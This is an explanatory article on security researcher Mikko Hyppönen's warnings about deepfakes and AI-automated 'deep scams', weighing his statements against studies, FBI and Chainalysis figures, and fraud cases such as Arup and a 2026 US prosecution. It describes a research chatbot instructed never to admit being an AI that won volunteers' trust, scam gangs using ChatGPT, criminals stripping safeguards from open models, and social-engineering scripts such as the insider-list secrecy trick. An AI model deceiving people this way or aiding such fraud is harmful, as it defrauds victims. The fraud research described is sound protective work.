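# Mikko Hyppönen on deepfakes and AI-enabled "deep scams"

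## Who is Mikko Hyppönen, and what has he said about AI and fraud?

Mikko Hyppönen (born 1969) is a Finnish computer security researcher, author and conference speaker. He spent 34 years analysing malicious software at one company and its successors. Since 2023 he has warned that generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, will change fraud in two ways. Criminals can use it to pose as someone the victim knows. They can also use it to automate a scam and run it against thousands of people at once, which Hyppönen calls a "deep scam". His fullest statements on the subject date from 2023 and 2024. The sources for them vary in quality: one text under his own name, some interviews, and summaries by journalists and event organisers who mix his words with their own.

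### Career and commercial ties

Hyppönen joined the Finnish company Data Fellows in 1991 as a database programmer. The firm also did some security work, and his boss handed him a floppy disk with a virus on it because he could read low-level machine code. He printed the program out and spent several days working through it with a pencil, as he recalled in Forcepoint's autumn 2023 podcast *The Spark of an AI Article in 1983, with Mikko Hypponen*. Data Fellows later renamed itself F-Secure. In 2022, F-Secure split off its business products into a new company, WithSecure, according to Iain Thomson of The Register. Hyppönen became WithSecure's chief research officer and kept a second post as F-Secure's principal research advisor. His book *If It's Smart, It's Vulnerable* appeared in English the same year.

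Hyppönen described two episodes from his F-Secure years that bear on fraud to the security specialist Eddy Willems in *From Viruses to Cyberwar*, a podcast recorded in Antwerp in 2026. In May 2000, F-Secure received the first sample of the Love Letter worm, which mailed itself to everyone in a victim's address book. Recipients clicked on what looked like a love letter from a neighbour or a colleague. In the summer of 2003, his laboratory left some infected test computers online to see what would happen. Two days later they began relaying spam. Hyppönen, who had spent more than ten years fighting hobbyists, realised that the malware's makers were now making money by selling access to hijacked machines.

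He resigned in 2025 and that August joined Sensofusion, a Finnish anti-drone company that he partly owns. The war in Ukraine was his main reason; he lives two hours from the Russian border. He told Willems that he would never again work for a cybersecurity company.

Both of his earlier employers sell security products, F-Secure mainly to consumers and WithSecure to businesses, and his warnings reached the public partly through their marketing. F-Secure's 2023 e-book *Staying ahead of cyber threats in the age of AI*, for which he wrote the introduction, ends with an advertisement for the F-Secure Total package. He gave one of his main interviews of 2024 at WithSecure's conference, and WithSecure paid for the interviewer's stay. F-Secure has since published a report for digital service providers on the scams of 2026, whose themes include deepfakes. Hyppönen also has personal interests in the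 subject. The speakers' bureau Champions Speakers offers him for hire as a lecturer on cybercrime and AI threats. Jeremy Snyder says on his podcast, *Modern Cyber with Jeremy Snyder*, that Hyppönen advises FireTail, an AI-security company that advertises on the podcast.

His warnings may still be right, but a general forecast of more and worse scams needs support from elsewhere, because a seller of protection would be expected to make one. He has also made several remarks that go against a seller's interest, and these deserve more weight. He told Forcepoint that "we have no technical solution" for a faked call from a chief executive. In January 2024, when he could have claimed a wave of deepfake fraud, he said he had seen three cases. He recommended then that people agree on a secret word in advance, which costs nothing.

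### Deepfakes, cloned voices, language models and CEO fraud

A deepfake is a video, audio clip or image that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Palmer (2026) explains in *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* that the word dates from 2017 and joins "deep learning", a machine-learning method, to "fake". Early deepfakes were mostly pranks featuring celebrities and politicians, and were fairly easy to spot.

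Voice cloning software takes a recording of a person and produces new sentences in that person's voice. One of the hosts in the Forcepoint conversation said the recording needed to be thirty seconds to a minute long. Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, wrote that faces, voices and whole-body imitations had improved during 2025 far beyond what many experts expected, and that voice cloning had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold". Hyppönen made his best-known statements before these improvements, about tools considerably weaker than the ones criminals can get now.

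A large language model is an AI system that has learned from a huge body of text and can write and hold conversations. In the e-book, Laura Kankaala, F-Secure's threat intelligence lead, describes it as predicting the most likely continuation one word at a time. It appeals to fraudsters because it is fluent in languages they don't know. Hyppönen likes to use Finnish, his own language, as an example. About five million people speak it and nobody set out to teach it to the models, but he told Forcepoint that the models probably speak it better than he does.

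CEO fraud is older than any of these tools. A criminal poses as the head of a company, by email or telephone, and gets an employee to send money or data. It is a form of business email compromise, which covers fraud that imitates or hijacks business correspondence. In a case Hyppönen investigated, the caller posed as the chairman of the board and began by telling a finance clerk that he was adding them to an insider list, which meant the clerk could not ask colleagues for advice. The caller did not use a deepfake, and a cloned voice would only have made the first minute of the call easier.

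### His statements, 2023 to 2024

Hyppönen gives the shortest version of his forecast in his introduction to F-Secure's 2023 e-book. He predicted that deepfakes would appear on dating sites, that romance scams would be "supercharged by faked images", and that language models would help automate phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or data) and scams of every sort. He added that telling real from fake would become the "overarching role of cybersecurity". Most of the practical advice in the rest of the e-book comes from Kankaala.

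In September 2023 he spoke at the Nordic Business Forum, a conference for executives, and was mostly upbeat. He told companies that ignoring AI would hurt them as ignoring the internet had hurt others. Towards the end he spoke briefly about fraud, describing a chief financial officer who takes a fake call from a chairman or chief executive asking for account information. "If it hasn't happened yet, it will", he said, according to Nordic Business Forum's *Mikko Hyppönen* (2023), the organiser's summary. He was describing a possibility and cited no actual case.

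A few weeks later, he told Forcepoint he worried that criminals would use language models to automate their scams. Business email compromise was already making them "massive amounts of money". He gave romance scams as an example of what automation could change. Most romance scammers handled one to three victims at a time, and only in languages they spoke. He thought a language model would let them work on thousands or tens of thousands at once and ignore the language barrier.

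*Cybersecurity guru Mikko Hyppönen’s 5 most fearsome AI threats for 2024*, published by The Next Web on New Year's Day 2024, lists deepfakes and "deep scams" as separate threats. The other three are malware that uses a language model to rewrite its own code, AI that finds zero-days (software flaws that the developer does not yet know about), and fully automated malware campaigns. Hyppönen said of deepfakes, "It's not happening in massive scale just yet", but he expected them to become a problem "in a very short time". The article also cites a 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud attempts, a figure the reporter took from the identity-verification company Onfido and did not attribute to Hyppönen.

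Later in 2024, a German editor interviewed Hyppönen at Sphere24, WithSecure's conference in Helsinki, for heise online's *These are the acute dangers of open source AI systems*. Asked what worried him, he named the same five things, again starting with deepfakes and deep scams. He said he did not expect AI companies' safeguards to stop criminals, because many of the language models criminals used were derived from Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to download, and anyone with the code can remove the restrictions. His exact wording is uncertain because he spoke English, heise published the interview in German, and the English version is a machine-assisted translation of the German.

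### Where fraud ranks among his concerns

Hyppönen's two 2024 interviews seem inconsistent at first. He told heise that deepfakes, deep scams and malware troubled him much more than the idea of AI systems slipping out of human control. TNW reported that he put fully automated malware first among the threats for 2024, although the article introduces its five items as in no particular order.

But he was answering different questions. In the heise interview, he contrasted a group of practical dangers, including fraud, with a more distant one, and he did not rank the dangers within the group. TNW's report does single out one danger, automated malware. This fits what he had told Forcepoint a few months earlier, when he called automated malware campaigns the "one big thing" he was still waiting for. Fraud therefore took two of the places in his top five but ranked below automated malware.

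He ranked them in that order because of speed. By 2023, WithSecure and its predecessors had used machine learning to detect malware for 18 years, while attackers still worked by hand. A security company's systems would block a malicious website within moments, and the criminals would notice the next morning and register a new address. Hyppönen compared this to table tennis between a robot and a human. If the attackers automated too, both players would be robots, and he admitted that he could only hope his side's was faster. As a malware researcher, he was ranking threats by how much they would upset a contest that defenders were winning, but defenders had no automated defence against a persuasive voice on the telephone to begin with.

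Hyppönen also took runaway AI seriously, but he put fraud ahead of it because fraud was nearer. He told TNW that he expected humans to become the second most intelligent beings on the planet within his lifetime, and that both the possible harm and the possible benefit were "bigger than anything ever".

### Black Hat 2025: attackers turn to people

On 6 August 2025, about to leave the industry, Hyppönen gave the opening keynote at Black Hat USA, a large security conference in Las Vegas. Black Hat (2025) announced the talk as "Three Decades in Cybersecurity: Lessons Learned and What Comes Next", and most of it was history. According to Gonzales (2025), in *Black Hat 2025*, he called 2003, the year malware began to make money, the biggest turning point in cybercrime. He concluded that security is better than it has ever been, citing the iPhone and the Xbox as devices that their makers have locked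 down well.

Gonzales reported Hyppönen's argument that this improvement leads criminals who can no longer break into a system to go after its users, with phishing and other forms of manipulation. Hyppönen repeated the point to Willems in 2026. Ten or fifteen years ago, he said, people could catch malware just by opening a web page, through holes in browser add-ons such as Java and Flash. Software makers closed those holes, and if technical weaknesses keep getting harder to exploit, "the attackers will go through humans". By this argument, deception would increase even without AI, because other attacks have become harder. Cheap deepfakes would then arrive when criminals already had good reason to want them.

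He also told the audience that AI is "one of the few fields where defenders are ahead of the attackers", according to IT Brew's *At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries* (2025). As evidence, he pointed to the zero-days that language models had discovered, and said he was "already losing count" of them. But Ian Paterson, who runs the security company Plurilock, told IT Brew that attackers have the edge because no compliance department slows them down, and that AI had already brought more high-quality phishing in many languages.

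Hyppönen and Paterson were largely talking about different problems. Hyppönen's evidence concerned flaws in code, which defenders can fix if they find them first, while Paterson's concerned messages to people. Being better at finding flaws does little to protect a clerk who answers a scammer's phone call, and Hyppönen himself had conceded in 2023 that technology could not solve that problem. The evidence he gave for his claim about defenders is therefore hard to extend to fraud.

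When someone clicks on a phishing link, security staff usually blame the user and prescribe more training. Hyppönen objected to this, arguing that the security systems had failed because the link should never have reached that person, according to WeLiveSecurity's report from the event. His position is somewhat at odds with his advice to Forcepoint two years earlier, when he said that the answer to CEO fraud was to educate the few employees who can move company money. The advice may differ because a mail filter can remove a link but can't intercept a phone call.

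### Since the keynote

Hyppönen's known statements from late 2025 and 2026 are less detailed than those from 2023 and 2024. In January 2026 he was the guest on Snyder's podcast, where they discussed topics including the ransomware attack on Jaguar Land Rover and an AI-assisted espionage campaign. Snyder writes that Hyppönen also provided "a reality check on the current state of deepfakes" but gives no details.

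In his long interview with Willems, Hyppönen discussed AI several times but not deepfake fraud. When Willems asked whether AI was changing the threats or only speeding up old ones, Hyppönen said it was changing everything, then talked about the benefits and dangers of technological revolutions in general. He was more specific about defence, saying that AI can learn what normal activity in a company looks like and flag anything unusual, and that attackers find it hard not to look unusual. Asked whether state-sponsored attacks or ordinary crime posed the greater long-term risk, he chose crime because states pick their targets while criminals go after everybody.

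## What are "deep scams", and does AI make fraud grow in this way?

The "deep" in Hyppönen's "deep scam" refers to the size of the fraud, which automation extends to a very large number of victims. The term is easy to confuse with "deepfake", where "deep" stands for deep learning, but a deep scam needs no faked media. A program that carries on 10,000 text conversations under invented names would count as a deep scam, while a single call to a finance clerk in a chief executive's cloned voice would not. TNW listed investment, phishing, property, ticket and romance scams as candidates, on the principle that automation can take over any work criminals do by hand.

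The evidence so far supports part of this forecast. Language models can win a stranger's trust over a week of chatting. Scam gangs use them daily, but mostly to help human workers write and translate. It is much less clear that automation has already multiplied the number of victims.

### From a few victims to 10,000

Hyppönen's usual example is the romance scam, in which a criminal builds a false relationship and then asks for money. The work is slow because the scammer has to reply at all hours, remember what the victim said last week and keep an invented life story consistent. This limits the scammer to the handful of victims Hyppönen described to Forcepoint. A language model removes that limit because it can answer many people at once, and it can write in whatever language each victim uses. Hyppönen described the result to TNW as "10,000 victims at the same time instead of three or four".

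Hyppönen based his praise of the models' Finnish on his own tests of Claude and GPT. Few foreign criminals know the language, and awkward phrasing used to give them away. NCSC-FI (2025), Finland's national cyber security centre, has since warned that criminals can easily use AI to polish a translated message until it sounds convincing.

TNW illustrated the idea with the Tinder Swindler, a conman who stole an estimated $10 million from women he met online. He could have approached far more women with a language model to write his lies, an image generator to supply the photographs and a translator for his messages. The comparison is the reporter's and is not attributed to Hyppönen in any quote.

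Hyppönen did discuss fake holiday lets, saying that image generators can produce "unlimited amounts of completely plausible Airbnbs". Airbnb scammers usually copy photographs from real listings, so a suspicious customer can catch them with a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online. A newly generated picture has no other copies, so using AI saves the scammer work and also defeats one of the few checks an ordinary customer can make.

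### The arithmetic, and what doesn't scale

A scammer's average profit per target is the chance of success times the amount the victim loses, minus the cost of the attempt.

In an invented example, one target in a hundred pays a scammer $5,000, so each attempt brings in $50 on average. If an attempt costs $200 in working time, the scammer loses an average of $150 per target. If software cuts that cost to $1, the scammer earns an average of $49 per attempt, or $490,000 from 10,000 attempts, even though the scam is no more persuasive and still fails 99 times in a hundred.

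Lower costs also change who is worth approaching. At $200 an attempt, a scammer breaks even when 4% of targets pay. At $1, only 0.02% need to pay, or one target in 5,000. Criminals now drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply, because weeks of conversation with them would be wasted. If conversations cost less, criminals would have less reason to drop anyone.

But the illustration leaves out other things that change as the number of targets grows, including the cost of accounts and competition between scammers. Insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) said scammers often pay $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a social media or dating profile. If the platform bans a $70 profile after it has contacted 70 people, the cost of each attempt doubles from $1 to $2. And when many gangs send similar messages to the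 same people, fewer recipients will believe any of them. In the illustration, though, the success rate could fall almost fifty-fold before the scam stopped making money, so competition might remove most of the profit without stopping the messages.

Moving the money is probably harder to scale than either. The hundred victims in the illustration would send half a million dollars, and a bank may question or block some of the transfers. Cryptocurrency makes it easier for criminals to move the money. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), Burns Koven, head of cyber threat intelligence at the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, told a US Senate committee about Chinese-language money-laundering networks that scammers can hire through online marketplaces. When the authorities disrupted one large marketplace, Huione Guarantee, its vendors carried on elsewhere. A growing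 scam can therefore buy more laundering services, although investigators can trace many of the payments and sometimes freeze them.

### Can a model win a victim's trust?

Gressel and colleagues tested whether low-cost AI conversations can persuade people. Each of 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two strangers for seven days, believing that the study was about how people form relationships online. One stranger was a person, and the other was a program built on two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The program added typing errors and delays to its messages and had instructions never to admit to being an AI. Both strangers followed a plan drawn from real scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform of a real scam.

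The program got 46% of the volunteers to comply, while the human partners got 18%, or roughly ten people compared with four. The volunteers also reported more trust in the program (p = 0.007) and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. One called its company "almost addictive". A few wondered whether they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them accepted the program's excuses.

The difference in compliance can't be used to predict how much more money an automated scammer would make. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The two sides recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so the apps may explain some of the gap. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message, and installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The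 more modest finding that matters for Hyppönen's argument is that the software did the slow, trust-building part of the scam without a person writing its replies, and did it no worse than the people it was compared with. The models used are well behind those available now.

Research on phishing suggests something similar for single messages. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 9,000 people at a large university, in which emails written by a model and made to look internal worked as well as emails by communications professionals. In the user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated emails that a model had tailored to an individual as more realistic than real phishing samples, with average scores of 4.17 and 3.77, and found them less suspicious. Emails that seemed more personal aroused less suspicion.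 Criminals used to need time to look up personal details, so automation should help them most with this task. However, the second study measured opinions, and people may click on more or fewer emails than their ratings suggest.

Jorij Abraham, who heads the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, gives a much larger effect in an interview in F-Secure's *Scam Intelligence & Impacts Report 2026* (2026). He puts the click rate at 54% for phishing texts written by AI and 12% for "standard attempts", but doesn't explain what the standard attempts were. If they were generic messages and the AI's were personal, much of the difference may come from the personal details, which a patient human could also have added.

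### Forced labour already provides the scale

Hyppönen's "three or four" victims is a fair estimate for a person working alone, but too low for the organised gangs that now run much of the business. These gangs keep workers, many of them victims of human trafficking, in guarded compounds, mainly in Southeast Asia. Gressel and colleagues write that such workers manage dozens of conversations at once. One American victim told Fortune (2026) that her scammer always called her "my queen" or "my love". She now thinks he was avoiding using the wrong name, because he was probably grooming dozens of people.

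In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built up their trust. If each of those 260 or so workers kept two dozen conversations going, the division would be talking to more than 6,000 people at a time without AI, which is already close to Hyppönen's 10,000. For a gang of this kind, automation would replace labour and make the operation harder to raid, since fewer workers would need housing. It would extend the gang's reach by less than his figures imply. Small groups and individuals who have no compound would see the largest increase in scale.

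Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them trafficking survivors. From late 2024 they also asked about AI, and all 34 people interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or asked it to make a draft sound like an upper-class professional. They also used it to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish and other languages. So language, one of the two limits in Hyppönen's argument, is largely no longer a barrier.

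The limit on the number of victims is easing more slowly. Some gangs were testing a system in which a model drafts replies to several victims at once for a single worker, but fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described automation pilots of any kind. None knew of a gang that had fully automated the trust-building stage, let alone the whole scam. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. In terms of the illustration, a gang that forces people to work has already pushed the cost of an attempt far below $200. This comparison dates from 2024 and 2025, and falling AI prices will narrow the difference. Gressel and colleagues expect full automation of the early stages to follow.

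But they expect people to keep handling the last stage. Once a victim trusts the scammer, ordinary workers hand the case to a senior specialist, who gets the victim to invest and deals with any doubts. The gangs consider this too important to leave to software. Even if a gang automated every earlier stage, it would still need enough specialists for all the victims whose trust it had won.

F-Secure (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a sample of documented AI-assisted scams. In 89% of them, criminals used AI to produce content, mostly better phishing emails or imitations of people. F-Secure found only "limited evidence" that criminals used AI to place calls or send text messages directly, and described chatbots that conduct long romance scams as an emerging concern. The finding is more credible because it runs against F-Secure's commercial interest.

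Payment records also offer some evidence that people still do much of the work. Burns Koven reported that income from romance-based investment scams drops noticeably during the week-long Chinese New Year holiday, even after adjustment for trends and seasons. She presented this as evidence that the gangs are in East and Southeast Asia. Software could also keep running through the holiday, so the drop suggests that the scams depend on human labor, although income could fall in the same way if only the money launderers stopped work.

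### What the loss figures show

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center began counting complaints that mention AI. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall. The averages and percentages below are calculated from the report's totals.

| Type of crime | All losses | AI-related losses | AI share | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related |
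|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| All types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% | $20,700 | $39,900 |

Romance scams, Hyppönen's main example, account for very little of the AI-related total. Part of the reason is that a romance scam that ends in a fake investment may be counted as investment fraud. The FBI also points out that many victims don't realise AI was involved, and a well-run chatbot would leave no sign that it was one. The count could also include scams that didn't use AI, for instance if a victim mentions AI because the scammer was selling a worthless "AI trading" scheme. 2025 is the first year of the count, so it can't show whether AI-related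 fraud is growing.

AI-related complaints involve about twice the average loss, mostly because so many of them concern investment fraud, where losses are large anyway. Among investment complaints alone, AI-related losses are only 22% larger than average, and in romance scams they are smaller than average. The figure for business email compromise is based on only 135 complaints.

The Consumer Federation of America put AI-enabled fraud higher, at $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's. The higher figure for AI-enabled fraud allows for victims who never report a crime, but it adds no evidence about how often criminals use AI.

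Burns Koven testified, using Chainalysis data, that scams linked to AI take in an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for other scams. They also receive 35.1 payments a day, compared with 3.89 for the others. She interprets this as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once. If that were right, it would be direct evidence of deep scams.

The classification is too narrow to support it. Chainalysis counts a scam as AI-linked if it can see a cryptocurrency payment from the scam to a Chinese vendor of AI tools. These vendors sell face-swapping software and deepfakes as well as language models, so the figure mixes Hyppönen's two threats. Scammers who buy AI by ordinary means are counted in the other group, as Burns Koven acknowledges, and the workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed all used ChatGPT. The comparison is therefore between scams that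 buy from certain vendors and all other scams, many of which may use AI every day.

The difference also doesn't show that AI caused the higher returns. A large, rich gang can afford more tools, and it makes more payments that Chainalysis can detect. According to the same testimony, scams that buy phishing kits have 688 times the dollar returns of regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk have 238 times. A batch of accounts can't plausibly multiply a scammer's income by 238. Those purchases are a sign of a big operation, and payments to an AI vendor probably are too. A better test would compare the same gangs' returns before and after they bought the tools.

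If deep scams were spreading, more people should be approached or robbed, but the data conflict on whether this is happening. F-Secure surveyed 10,000 people in ten countries in January 2026. The share who met a scam attempt at least once a month was 56%, the same as a year earlier, while the share of victims who lost money rose from 22% to 52%. Chainalysis's figures also suggest larger losses more than additional victims. The average scam payment rose by 253% in 2025, to $2,764, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. Total takings, which had exceeded $12 billion in each recent year, grew far less, to an estimated $17 billion. If both figures cover the same payments, scammers received fewer payments than the year before. But complaints to the FBI from Americans aged 60 and over rose in 2025, by 79% for investment fraud and 34% for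 romance scams. None of these sources measures how much of the change is due to AI.

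## How do criminals use faked voices and faces, and which cases support his warning?

Hyppönen warns that a fraud using one convincing deepfake can cost a company millions. This warning is easier to test than his forecast about deep scams, because victims and prosecutors can describe individual cases. Several large cases have come to light since 2023, and they support what he said about the damage. It is less clear how often such frauds happen, because authorities that collect fraud reports hear of few deepfakes, while surveys of companies suggest that attempts are common.

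### How an impersonation fraud runs

The criminals first look for an employee who can send money. Hyppönen told Forcepoint that only "a handful of employees" can do this, even in a large organisation. Companies that publish details about their staff, or post videos of them, make these employees easier to find. *Week 31* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says such companies will be the main victims of scams that use deepfaked bosses.

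Next, the criminals need recordings of the person they want to imitate. A chief executive usually has plenty online, in interviews and conference talks, and voice cloning needs less and less audio. In 2023, the Forcepoint host estimated that it needed up to a minute. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) gives 20 to 30 seconds, and the NCSC now gives about ten. These figures are only roughly comparable, since they may refer to copies of different quality.

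People often ask the NCSC whether silent calls from unknown numbers are meant to capture their voices. The NCSC knows of no fraud in which criminals cloned a voice from a brief "hello". It mentions reports of callers who rang people, mainly at companies, to get a voice sample, which requires keeping them talking for long enough. This is too slow for mass scams, and the criminals behind those can use clips that people have already posted.

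For video, the software usually animates a single still picture, so it may get the person's normal movements and expressions wrong, and the lips may not quite match the speech.

The criminal then contacts the employee by phone or in a video meeting. A call takes more work than an email, but it can be more persuasive, and the tools now allow a conversation in real time. Typically the "boss" wants an urgent payment to a supplier abroad, and the story includes a reason why the employee can't phone the real boss. But the fake chairman or chief executive in Hyppönen's 2023 talk might only ask the employee to add a new client to the database, according to Nordic Business Forum. That false entry could make a later payment look routine.

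Finally, the employee sends the money to an account the criminals control, and they move it on before anyone checks. US prosecutors have charged one gang that allegedly used accounts in nine countries, from Portugal to Singapore. According to Markovic (2026), in *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses*, the gang converted the payments into cryptocurrency to hide where they came from, then shared them out.

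### The insider list

In Hyppönen's most detailed example, a supposed board chairman called a finance clerk and began by imposing secrecy. He said he was putting the clerk on the company's "insider list", effective immediately. He said the call was confidential and that the clerk could discuss it only with him or with the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. He then demanded that the clerk answer yes or no to whether they understood.

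Companies with traded shares do keep insider lists, which record who knows confidential information that could move the share price, and people on the list must keep that information secret. A clerk who believes the caller will therefore think that asking a colleague whether the call sounds right would be a serious breach of the rules. The caller has ruled out the quickest and easiest check before mentioning any money. The exception for the general counsel makes the rule sound more authentic and adds little risk for the caller, since a clerk may well hesitate to bother the company's top lawyer about an instruction from the chairman.

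The trick also flatters the clerk. Hyppönen described the clerk coming back from the call and telling curious colleagues that the conversation was secret. Speaking as the clerk, he said, "So suddenly I'm more important than you". People who feel trusted are more willing to do what the caller asks.

Hyppönen introduced the story as an example of what these criminals manage "even without deep fakes". Even with a cloned voice, they still need a convincing reason why a payment is urgent and why nobody else may know about it.

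### Hyppönen's own examples

Hyppönen told Forcepoint that a phone call from a fake finance chief and a television clip of a fake president were "different categories of problems". His warnings about companies concern private calls, but most of the fakes he has shown or discussed were public.

Hyppönen opened his talk at Sphere23, WithSecure's 2023 conference in Helsinki, with a deepfake of himself. As he walked on stage, his image appeared on a huge screen behind him and spoke in a woman's voice, with mouth movements and expressions that matched her words seamlessly, according to the Dutch-language technology magazine Computable. A colleague had recorded the text. The demonstration showed how easily someone else could make him appear to say things he hadn't said, but it was prepared in advance and nobody could question it, whereas a criminal on a video call has to respond to what the victim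 says.

In the same talk he discussed a faked photograph of an explosion next to the Pentagon, posted earlier that month by an account called "Bloomberg Feed". The account had a verification mark and impersonated the news company Bloomberg. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, fell sharply and recovered within ten minutes. Hyppönen said "it's all about money", because anyone who knows when prices will drop can profit from the fall. That motive is plausible, but Computable's article mentions no evidence that anyone traded on the hoax. The picture was also not a deepfake in the strict sense, because it didn't imitate a person.

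The Elon Musk videos are closer to ordinary fraud. F-Secure reported in its 2023 e-book that it had seen deepfakes on X and TikTok of Musk talking about a cryptocurrency investment he had nothing to do with. It said other faked videos asked viewers directly for payments to a charity or a get-rich-quick scheme. The page links to a post on Hyppönen's account, but the text is F-Secure's and does not quote him.

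TNW's reporter, not Hyppönen, gave the example of an October 2023 TikTok video that appeared to show the YouTube star MrBeast offering new iPhones for $2. The reporter also cited Onfido's figure of a 3,000% rise, which is of little use without the starting number, since a rise of that size could turn one case into 31 or a thousand into 31,000. The same applies to the World Economic Forum's figure of a 1,740% increase in North American cases between 2022 and 2023.

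### Had it already happened?

In September 2023, Hyppönen said of a fake call to a finance chief, "if it hasn't happened yet, it will". Such a scam may already have happened four years earlier. In 2019, news media reported that the head of a British energy company had sent €220,000 to a fraudulent account after a call from someone he took for the managing director of the parent company. Deutsche Bank's *Deepfakes*, a guide for customers, presents the case as a well-known example of a voice faked in real time.

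But the evidence that the criminals used AI is thin. The story reached the press through the company's insurer, and the Deutsche Bank guide contains no evidence that software produced the voice. A human mimic might also have produced it. People are also quick to recognise a voice they expect to hear, as the NCSC has found with "shock calls". In these calls, a fake police officer tells parents that their child has caused or suffered a serious accident and briefly puts a sobbing "son" or "daughter" on the line. Many parents are convinced that they heard their own child. The NCSC can't tell whether the callers used a cloned voice or frightened people only thought they recognised one.

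In another early case, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance said in 2022 that scammers had made a "hologram" of him to get access to project teams (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*). So Hyppönen's forecast was a safe one, because the technology existed, CEO fraud was already profitable, and his wording allowed for cases he hadn't heard of. His statement the following January is a better test because it included a number.

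### From three cases to $129 million

By January 2024, Hyppönen had seen only three financial scams with convincing deepfakes, but he expected the number to rise quickly. A far bigger case followed early that year, when an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee had been suspicious at first but put his doubts aside and sent the criminals $25.6 million in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. According to Prakash, a week passed between the first contact and the start of the company's inquiries.

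The evidence of AI use is much stronger here than in the energy company case, because Arup itself confirmed that the criminals used fake voices and images. Arup also said the criminals had not compromised any of its internal systems, so the case is a good example of Hyppönen's later argument that attackers target people when computers are hard to break into. The number of faces on the call probably mattered too, since an employee who doubts one voice may be reassured when several colleagues behave as if nothing is wrong.

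On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced a case several times larger. They charged Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit with defrauding companies around the world, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the department's term for AI). Authorities in Spain and the United Kingdom had arrested the three men between June and September. The US was still seeking their extradition when it announced the charges, which have not been tested at trial.

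Prosecutors say the scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and cost its victims more than $129 million (ABC News, *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs*, 2026). An employee would get a call from someone with the voice or face of the company's chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. The caller told the employee to contact lawyers at a large international law firm who were supposedly working on the same deal. A gang member posing as one of those lawyers then told the employee to wire the money.

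Soall mostly played British lawyers, according to Markovic. He kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which included lines to stop victims from discussing the calls with colleagues. This is close to the insider-list trick. The caller in Hyppönen's case let the clerk speak to one lawyer, and this gang went further by supplying the lawyer. This also makes the voices easier to fake, because an employee may know how the chief executive sounds but has probably never met the outside lawyer, so only the chief executive's voice has to resemble a particular person's. Prosecutors say the gang nevertheless used AI to imitate lawyers too.

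ABC News lists losses for six of the victims, from $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. The six, which also include two hospital systems and a pet food company, lost $31.9 million in total, an average of about $5.3 million. If the remaining victims lost similar amounts, the gang succeeded roughly two dozen times in 20 months. If prosecutors picked out the largest losses, the number of successful scams would be higher.

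The case also suggests that official statistics miss a good deal of AI-enabled fraud. The FBI linked only $30 million of business email compromise losses to AI in 2025, while this gang allegedly took an average of $77 million a year. Some of its victims were outside the United States and may never have complained to the FBI. Others probably didn't know when they reported the loss that software had produced the voice on the phone.

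### The fake Musk returns

The use of public deepfakes has grown too. In October 2026, scammers used a deepfake of Musk in a livestream to promote a fake Tesla cryptocurrency giveaway. Colliander (2026) reports in *Falsk Musk lovade dubbla pengarna* that they timed it to coincide with Tesla's presentation of its new Roadster on 15 October, when interest was at its height. The fake Musk promised to double any cryptocurrency viewers sent.

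The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reported in its November 2026 post *Consumer Protection Tuesday* that more than 500,000 people watched. In about two hours, hundreds of its customers tried to send money to the scammers. Coinbase says its automated defences stopped $4.7 million, about 91% of the total. It had not said how much got through, as Colliander notes, but its figures imply a little under half a million dollars. That estimate covers only Coinbase's customers, and viewers could also have paid from accounts elsewhere.

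If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, under 0.2% of the audience tried to pay through Coinbase. If nobody had intervened, the criminals could still have collected about $5 million in two hours. A public deepfake can make money even if nearly everyone who sees it ignores it, whereas a fake call to a finance clerk has to convince that one person. The Coinbase figures come from a company advertising its own defences, but they show that the scam F-Secure described in 2023 was still running three years later, and on a large scale.

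### How common are deepfake frauds?

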